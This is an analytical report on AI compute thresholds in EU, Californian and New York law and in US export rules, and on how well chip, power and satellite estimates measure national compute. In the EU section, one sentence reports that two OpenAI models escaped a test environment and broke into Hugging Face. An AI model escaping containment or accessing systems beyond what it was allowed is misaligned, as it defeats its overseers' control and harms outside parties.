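Under the European Commission's guidelines, estimates may be off by 30% in either direction. A developer who reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith could have used up to 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the 10²⁵ limit. All operations count equally, whatever the number of bits, which makes the total easier to calculate but treats a 4-bit operation like a 32-bit one. The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the EU's AI Act, but they don't bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the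 act authoritatively.

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. A company can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

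The Commission has few people to do this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Setting a threshold also doesn't ensure that officials learn about everything a company does. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the act, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post, according to *EU AI regulation enters the "substantive enforcement" stage* (Gao, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

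The threshold may change, since the Commission can adjust it without a new law. France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that a review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but that by April the Commission had not committed to a change and tens of models looked likely to pass the 10²⁵ threshold within months.

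Technical standards are also missing. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had still not requested any for general-purpose models. Developers have the guidelines and a voluntary code of practice, but no official standard for calculating compute.

### California and New York: counting compute and revenue

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A model can therefore start below the threshold and cross it months later.

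The act then sorts developers by revenue. Those with more than $500 million a year must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Smaller developers of frontier models need to publish only a lighter transparency report, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

Training compute gives some information about the model, while revenue shows whether the company can afford the paperwork. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing could train a model with 10²⁷ operations and still have only the lighter duties. That is an odd result if the aim is to watch the most capable models, though the revenue test also spares a university or small firm the heavier duties if its model exceeds the compute threshold.

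SB 53 also sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. The law therefore covers both compute planning and AI oversight, but officials would need quite different data for each.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same two thresholds. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the state opened its registration portal on 10 November. Large developers must register and publish a safety framework, and every developer of a frontier model must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The state will exempt those reports from its public records law, so they will help officials more than outside researchers.

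The version of the act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 defined a large developer differently, based on whether the company had spent over $100 million on compute to train frontier models. The legislature has since repealed and replaced that text, according to the New York State Senate. Compute spending is closer to what an overseer cares about, but revenue is easier to check because companies already report it to investors and tax authorities.

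New York goes further than California on data collection in one respect. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The developer must renew the statement every two years and whenever ownership of the model changes. The state will therefore have a list of who controls the models, but not necessarily of the clusters that trained them.

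The penalties are small by European standards, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act in November 2026. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, one of three state laws that the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. It starts to apply in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

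### The US order of 2023: counting a cluster

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set the first American compute threshold for AI models. It required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences, such as DNA. The lower threshold reflected the worry that a fairly small model could help someone design a dangerous organism.

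The order had a separate threshold for clusters. It covered any group of machines in one data centre, connected by a network of more than 100 gigabits per second, whose theoretical maximum speed was at least 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. Owners had to report where the cluster was and how much computing power it had, whatever they used it for, so the government would learn about the capacity before anyone started a large run on it.

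A cluster at the main cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, running at 40% of its maximum, reaches the main model threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. A cluster of 20,000 H100s has a fifth of the threshold speed, so at the same utilisation it would take about five months. Its owner would not have had to report the cluster, but the developer would still have had to report the model, so each threshold covered some cases that the other missed.

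The order did not specify the number format for its speed threshold. The OECD's experts met the same difficulty when they looked for a single unit. 60,000 H100s have a maximum speed of about 5.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, which is well below the threshold, but they exceed it with 8-bit numbers.

The order also directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify foreign customers and report any who trained highly capable models. Providers would not have had to report large training runs by American customers. Heim and colleagues used the requirement as their main case and proposed extending the record keeping to American customers whose compute use reached frontier levels.

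President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department completed its rules for cloud providers. For nearly 15 months, the order had given federal officials a legal basis for collecting the location and size of the country's largest AI clusters. No other rule in the table requires reporting of both.

### The diffusion rule: counting a country's chips

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that counted chips by country and divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies faced no national limit, while exports to countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, remained largely barred. Most other countries could each import AI chips equivalent to at most about 50,000 H100s from 2025 to 2027. A country that put all of those chips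 in one cluster could still complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months.

The Commerce Department set the cap at about 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure from its export controls. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 at either its 16-bit speed (989 × 16) or its 8-bit speed (1,979 × 8), so the measure avoids the confusion over number formats in the 2023 order. The measure comes close to the common unit that the OECD's experts couldn't find, but only because it ignores memory, networks and software, which they wanted to include.

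A country could hold more chips than the headline cap. Each buyer could import up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these did not count towards the national total. Neither did chips already in the country or chips from suppliers outside the reach of American law, such as Huawei.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. To apply the caps, American officials would have needed to keep a running total of chips shipped to each country. That total would have been closer to a measure of national AI compute than anything the OECD publishes.

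## The sceptical view: why compute may be the wrong thing to count

American officials never kept that running total of chips, and it would have helped them oversee frontier models only if the amount of compute is a good guide to what those models can do.

Like Sastry and colleagues, researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, think that compute indicates how capable a model is, at least among models of the same type. They also say that a rule based on compute automatically spares small developers, because the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) makes a similar case, but only for the years when most progress came from pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. In those years, regulators could see who was gathering chips and roughly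 predict how good the next model would be.

Sceptics doubt that this still holds, and some doubt that it ever held for the dangers that matter.

### Better methods need less compute

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer calculations, for example by cleaning the training data or changing the model's design. They call this algorithmic progress and usually express it as the factor by which the necessary compute falls each year.

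Estimates of that factor differ a lot. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses about 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts the results of many tests on one scale, estimates about 9 for the most efficient models of their time, with a range from 3 to 40. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold, better data reduced the necessary compute by a factor of 12 and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced it by a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year.

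The table applies these rates to a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, the threshold in California and New York.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.9 | 3.6 years |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 3 | 2.1 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central estimate | 9 | 1 year |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, top of range | 40 | 7 to 8 months |

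All of these estimates imply that developers will be able to match today's largest models with much smaller training runs before most governments can amend a law.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The data seemed to strengthen the sceptics' case. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how the loss is calculated. At each step in a text the model has not seen, a program looks up the probability the model gave to the correct next word or part of a word. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so a lower loss means better predictions.

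*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the data for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. It fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

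If better methods caused all of this, total training compute would be a poor guide to progress at OpenAI. But the chart plots loss against dates, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training FLOP, which would help to separate better methods from larger runs. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, offers the less dramatic explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and in 2026 both fixed the problem and applied the research it had accumulated. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it tested the models on a small amount of text. The jump is probably real, but it is weak evidence about how much of the progress came from methods.

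The best reply to the sceptics is that leading developers usually adopt better methods and train on more chips as well, rather than using the methods to save compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that the compute used to train frontier models has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 each year over the past decade.

Many methods also work best for those with the most compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations one at a time from a small model and found that all of them together explained less than a tenfold gain. Most of the gain they could reconstruct came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the switch to the transformer from an older design called the LSTM, and a better balance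 between model size and the amount of data. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

These experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so the results for frontier models are extrapolations, but they fit the slow progress that Patel and Han found in small models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, also treats it as well known that many innovations help little, or do harm, in small training runs.

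As training becomes more efficient, a ranking of countries by compute remains a reasonable guide to which of them could build the next frontier model, but each year it becomes a worse guide to which could build one like today's. If a training run takes 9,000 chips this year and efficiency triples annually, the same run will take 3,000 chips next year and 1,000 the year after. A country that has had 1,000 chips throughout will then be able to do the run, even though its total hasn't changed. Anyone watching for such runs would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters.

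### What a training total can miss

After pretraining, developers put a model through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and a program rewards successful attempts. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz argues that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training stages and from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed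 it to reasoning models.

This objection would be decisive against a rule that counted only pretraining, but the European and Californian totals both include reinforcement learning. It is a bigger problem for Pachocki's alternative, in which developers would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and stop at each one until they could monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's loss curve, but pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would give developers a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

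Inference is a more serious omission. A model often does better if it generates more text before answering or makes several attempts, and this uses compute after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold rules and finds that none imposes any duty related to inference. Ord warned in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a model trained with less compute than the threshold might, with enough inference, become as powerful as one above it.

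Ord also described the main limit on this, which is that many techniques stop helping after a while. Most of the compute might be wasted if someone gave a model of GPT-4's level 100,000 times as much for inference. But this limit may not last, since even in early 2025 Ord could show results that kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase. One possible remedy is to have two thresholds, 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining for any model and perhaps 10²⁴ for models trained to make good use of long inference. The lower threshold would probably cover many developers, because training models to reason at length has become routine.

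Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), this separates what a model can do from the original training run. The European Commission does not count the compute that went into the larger model, so a very capable distilled model can fall well below the threshold.

However, the developer who trained the larger model would have been subject to the rules. A threshold is therefore better suited to catching the first appearance of a capability than its spread. The delay between the two may be short. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put open-weight models, which anyone can download, only six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities.

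Once a model is available to download, a country needs compute only to run it. National totals are more informative about running models than about training them, because most AI compute is not used for training. In their forecasts, Kumar and Manning assume that 40% of AI compute went to training released models in 2025 and 2026, falling to 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to inference and research experiments.

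Suppose a country has 10,000 accelerators and each sustains 10¹⁴ FLOP/s when running a model. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so the country could generate 5 million tokens a second. At 50 tokens a second each, that could serve 100,000 people or AI agents at once, even if nobody in the country has ever trained a large model.

### The same compute, very different dangers

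Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, made an early version of the wider case in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, and that the thresholds governments were adopting would probably fail to reduce risk. One example was Llama 3 8B, which outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B. By the usual formula, Llama took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train and Falcon 3.8 × 10²⁴, so the better model used about a fifth of the compute.

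The evidence on efficiency has grown since then, but the more lasting part of the argument is that training compute doesn't measure what people do with a model. A chatbot that refuses to help with a cyberattack has the same training compute as a copy whose owner has removed the safeguards. A small model that wrongly rejects people for loans can do a lot of harm, even though its training compute is far below 10²⁵ FLOP.

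Specialised models are probably the hardest case for defenders of thresholds. Epoch AI searched for biology models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and found none that developers had made public. A biology model could therefore be dangerous and still be far below the general thresholds in Europe, California and New York. President Trump removed the lower American threshold for such models when he revoked the 2023 order.

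Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that a compute threshold should be a first filter. They do not claim that compute measures danger. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, and an outsider can check the estimate, at much less cost than testing every model. Officials would then look more closely at the models above the threshold and use what they find to decide what safeguards those models need.

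This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds apply to harmless models, because the developer of a harmless model loses only some time and money on tests that the model then passes. It is a much weaker answer when a dangerous model is below the threshold, because the threshold then never triggers a closer look. Efficient methods, long inference and distillation all make such misses more likely. The Commission can help by designating a smaller model, but its officials first have to find out about that model in some other way. Some developers may also evade the rules. *The Closing Window* (2026) stresses that thresholds work only while dangerous models need large, monitored clusters.

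A national compute total is an even worse measure of danger than a compute threshold, because it counts chips used to analyse hospital scans together with those used to train frontier models.

### How many models are above the thresholds

A first filter also has to leave officials with a manageable number of models. Epoch AI's public list includes 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Two of them, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶), are above 10²⁶. The list stops around mid-2025, so the true numbers are certainly higher now.

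Even those 33 are uncertain. Epoch AI rates only nine of its estimates as high-precision and gives no figure for eight models. It also could not rule out another 22. Where developers disclosed too little, it often inferred the compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Estimates made this way cannot be evidence that compute predicts performance, because the method is based on that assumption.

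In April 2025 Kumar and Manning counted about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶. They forecast that by the end of 2028 there would be 165 above 10²⁵ (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (45 to 148). A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast 10 models above 10²⁶ by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 2027, it forecast about 10 in its cautious scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one.

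These forecasts are hard to check because the public list ends before the first of those dates. One of their inputs has held up well. Kumar and Manning used an estimate that the world's stock of AI-relevant compute would grow 2.25 times a year, and Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. But Kumar and Manning's central forecast assumes that the compute used for AI grows faster, by 4.1 times a year, so their counts could still be too high. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably soon pass 10²⁵, which at least points in the same direction as the forecasts.

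Heim and Koessler's defence relies on governments revising thresholds as conditions change, but those changes can justify moving a threshold in either direction. The growing number of models is a reason to raise it, while more efficient training is a reason to lower it. The choice depends on what a government fears. The threshold should fall as methods improve if the concern is a particular ability, such as help with making a biological weapon, but rise as the newest models use more compute if the concern is their unknown abilities.

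Kumar and Manning tested a limit that rises with the largest training run so far, counting only models that used at least a tenth of its compute. Their central forecast is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which would be much easier for a small office to handle. But a model would drop out once somebody trained another with more than ten times its compute, however dangerous the first model was. With Grok-3 as the largest, the limit would have been 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and only six of the 25 models with a compute figure on Epoch AI's list would have met it, not including GPT-4.

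### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) proposes that laws on frontier AI cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. This would avoid many of the difficulties above. A company's duties would not depend on whether a model's abilities came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or inference, and they could cover things that affect all its models, such as security and how it uses them internally.

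California and New York base their heaviest duties on a developer's revenue as well as on training compute. A more ambitious proposal was under discussion in Washington in 2026. Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. An agency would supervise the organisation and hear appeals, which could then go to a federal court. Critics expect the industry to capture such a body or its rules to stifle development.

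Any law of this kind still has to define a frontier developer. New York's first test, spending on compute, would require measuring compute again. A small firm that releases a dangerous open-weight model would escape both that test and the revenue test that replaced it. Company-based rules are therefore probably better for supervising the few largest developers, while a threshold for models remains useful for noticing newcomers.

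They would also need figures organised by company. If an American developer had clusters in five countries, its compute would be split among five national totals, none of which would show the developer's name.

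## Whether national figures can reveal a frontier training run

A national total could still help a regulator without identifying the developer. If it showed that someone in the country could complete a training run above a legal threshold, or was already conducting one, the regulator would know where to start its inquiries. Whether the total can show this depends on how large such a run is compared with the country's other computing.

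### From chips to a training run

Take a chip rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is roughly an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation it does 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP every second, so for the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP:

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 290,000 chip-days

Training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days takes about 3,200 of these chips. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California and New York, takes 32,000 in the same time. With a year to train, a developer could reach 10²⁵ FLOP with 800 chips. The OECD would put a zone with only eight chips, the number in one standard server, in its top tier, although they would take 99 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

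The 40% is an assumption, though a fair one for a large run. Meta reported 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 allows another check, because its developer disclosed how long the chips ran. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites the figure of 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. That is 116,000 chip-days. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The formula above predicts 95,000 chip-days for that amount, which is almost a fifth too low because DeepSeek got only about a third of the chips' 16-bit rating.

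Number formats add to the uncertainty. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which double an H100's rated speed. In theory that would halve the number of chips needed, but the reduction is probably smaller. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of V3's training and achieved only a sixth of the 8-bit rated speed.

The table shows how many chips a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs to finish in 90 days at different levels of utilisation. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs ten times as many.

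| Chip | Speed (H100 = 1) | 30% | 40% | 50% | Power at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 0.3 | 13,700 | 10,300 | 8,200 | 10 MW |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 1 | 4,300 | 3,200 | 2,600 | 5 MW |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 2.5 | 1,700 | 1,300 | 1,000 | 3 MW |

An estimate that uses the number of chips but not their type or utilisation could therefore be wrong by a factor of 13. A country with 2,000 accelerators might finish the run in two months or need more than a year. Chip type matters much more than utilisation and is easier to find out. The OECD already records which chip models each zone offers, so most of this uncertainty would disappear if it could add the number of each.

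The OECD's present count can also miss a large machine, the opposite of its error with the eight-chip zone. Japan's ABCI 3.0, a public machine, has 6,128 Nvidia H200s with a stated peak of 6.22 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. At 40% of that speed, one user with the whole machine could reach the EU threshold in less than seven weeks. Japan's total excludes it because none of the seven cloud providers in the OECD's data runs it.

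### From electricity to a training run

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that an H100 and its share of the server draw 1,275 watts. Epoch AI assumes that cooling and other overheads add 20% at peak load at companies such as Google and Amazon, and 40% elsewhere. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip and 20% overhead, the smaller run draws 3,200 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 5,000 kilowatts, or 5 MW, and the larger draws 50 MW. Epoch AI adds another 14% for computing equipment outside the AI servers. If that is right and the overhead is 40%, the smaller run draws 6.5 MW.

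Power varies less than the number of chips, because newer chips do more work per watt. The smaller run needs about 13 MW with A100s at 30% utilisation and about 2 MW with B200s at 50%, a factor of 6, while the number of chips varies by a factor of 13. So if a regulator doesn't know which chips a site has, the site's electricity use is a better guide than its number of chips to the largest run it could do.

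But even 50 MW is very little compared with the power a country's data centres draw. The table compares the two runs with the national and global figures from earlier sections, and with a hypothetical small country.

| Data centres | Average power | Run of 10²⁵ | Run of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2025 | 55 GW | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| United States, 2024 | 21 GW | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| China, 2024 | 12 GW | 0.04% | 0.4% |
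| United Kingdom, 2024 (computing equipment only) | 1.8 GW | 0.2% | 2% |
| Imaginary small country | 0.1 GW | 5% | 50% |

These are shares while the run lasts. In an annual total, a run of 90 days would make up only a quarter as much.

Neither run would be visible in the United States or China. The estimates for China alone have differed by far more than 0.4%. In the UK, the larger run would equal about two months of the growth McKinsey expects up to 2030. People would probably notice only the larger run, and only in the small country. Even there, officials would see only that demand had risen by half, which could equally mean that a company had opened several ordinary data centres.

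All of this assumes that the chips were idle or absent before the run began. If a company moves 32,000 busy chips from answering customers' questions to training a model, the country's electricity use hardly changes.

A regulator could learn more from a meter at a single site, since a training run keeps the load high for weeks. Authorities in the EU hold yearly figures for individual data centres, but a yearly figure cannot show this pattern. It can't narrow the search much either. A conventional data centre draws 10 to 25 MW, so almost any could power the smaller run if it had the right chips.

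### Counts that include quantities

Epoch AI publishes several datasets that estimate how much compute exists, which the OECD does not try to do. Most use the H100-equivalent as their unit. To convert to this unit, analysts divide a chip's rated 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiply by the number of chips. The unit ignores memory, networks and software, as the American export measure does, but it makes different chips roughly comparable.

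The most detailed of the datasets covers individual data centres. Analysts find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. In the images, they look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. They count the cooling units and fans, estimate how much heat these can remove, and work out how much power the computers inside can draw. They then estimate the number of chips from the power, usually by assuming that the owner installed the chips it was buying at the time. American operators normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and analysts can also use the application, which may include blueprints and the number of buildings.

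Where Epoch AI could check the cooling estimates, they were fairly accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, the seven cooling towers implied 210.5 MW of cooling, and a permit implied almost exactly the same amount. For each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW. But the method can produce large errors. At a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, analysts mistook one kind of cooling unit for another and first estimated 1.5 GW, which was impossible for a building of that size. Epoch AI thinks a typical estimate of the power drawn by a site's computing equipment has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

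Incomplete coverage is the bigger weakness. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the dataset included 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gave the September figure as 44%, across 86 sites. Most of the sites are in the United States. The analysts warn that many data centres below 100 MW may be missing. This is a serious gap for a regulator because even the 10²⁶ run needs only half that much power. Some larger sites are also hard to assess. Amazon's standard buildings, for example, have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

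Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates chip numbers from the sellers' side. For Nvidia, Epoch AI splits the company's reported quarterly revenue among chip types, then divides each share by an estimated price. Nvidia's chief executive has said that the company sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next, Blackwell, outside China up to October 2025. The model's estimates are 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The first is not an independent check, because Epoch AI had adjusted its prices for the H100's generation partly in light of that disclosure. The second is about 15% too low. In most of the dataset's 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower. The estimates for Amazon are the least certain.

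Sales figures include chips that end up in private clusters and small sites. But they don't show where the chips went, and some of the chips may not be installed yet. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. The smaller run's 3,200 chips are 0.02% of that total, and the larger run's 32,000 are 0.2%. OpenAI alone had access to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for more than 50 of the larger runs at once.

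Epoch AI has estimated national shares from two very different kinds of evidence. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used public data on more than 500 systems to estimate that the United States had 75% of AI supercomputing power and China 15%. A newer dataset uses customs records, which work well because almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. Using that method, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The two methods roughly agree on the American share, which is reassuring, but the Chinese figures are less certain. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the supercomputer figures as a lower bound because the data include only verified systems.

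The customs data also show that the choice of unit matters. Yam News, a Taiwanese news site, reported in October 2026 that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the compute. The average chip in China is therefore about half as fast as the average elsewhere, and counting chips would make China's share of compute look almost twice as large as it is.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

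*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) applies the satellite method to one of China's largest AI data centres. Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern zone has few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that it probably holds ordinary servers and left it out. In the other zones, they found four completed buildings with enough cooling for 286 MW of computing equipment.

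Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) then checks whether the buildings were in use. In one satellite image, water vapour seemed to hang over a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when a fan moves while the satellite takes its picture. Three of the four buildings showed signs of operation. The paper also adjusts for the area's rack occupancy of about 76%, and puts the equipment in use at 170 MW.

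Cottier and Bye used Huawei's chip sales, and a four-month delay between sale and use, to estimate that the site had about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100. The total came to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

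A factor of four between the ends of the interval makes surprisingly little difference to whether a threshold run is possible.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, low end | 36,000 | 8 days | 80 days |
| Horinger, central estimate | 81,000 | 3.6 days | 36 days |
| Horinger, high end | 141,000 | 2 days | 21 days |
| Colossus 2 | About 1.1 million | 6 hours | 2.5 days |

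These times assume that one developer has the whole site and keeps up 40% utilisation, which is harder with a million chips than with ten thousand, so real runs would take longer. Even at the low end, Horinger could produce a model above the American thresholds in less than three months. A planner who wants to know who is ahead would conclude that Huawei's site is far behind, but a regulator who wants to know where such a model could come from would have to include both sites.

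### Smuggled chips and private clusters

Smugglers bring AI chips into China despite American export controls. Nobody declares these chips, so they are a source of error in any national total.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI compute. The estimate draws on two methods. One starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations described as diverted or missing, and scales that total up on the assumption that only about a quarter of cases come to light. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each sells. The two methods gave central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000.

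The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because both depend on guesses about what nobody has seen and they share some of the same cases. But the true number is very unlikely to be small. Trade statistics also point to large-scale smuggling. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

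Smuggling distorts two national totals. If a company imports chips into Malaysia and secretly sends them on to China, Malaysia's total is too high and China's is too low. A regulator who trusted the import records would look for a training run in Malaysia instead of China.

The smuggling estimate has a range about 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, which is 40 times what the larger run needs. Estimates of China's whole stock are no more precise. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented and smuggled compute, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Even ordinary mistakes can involve more compute than a frontier run. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an inconsistency in its data on chip owners that had added around a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, to the world total.

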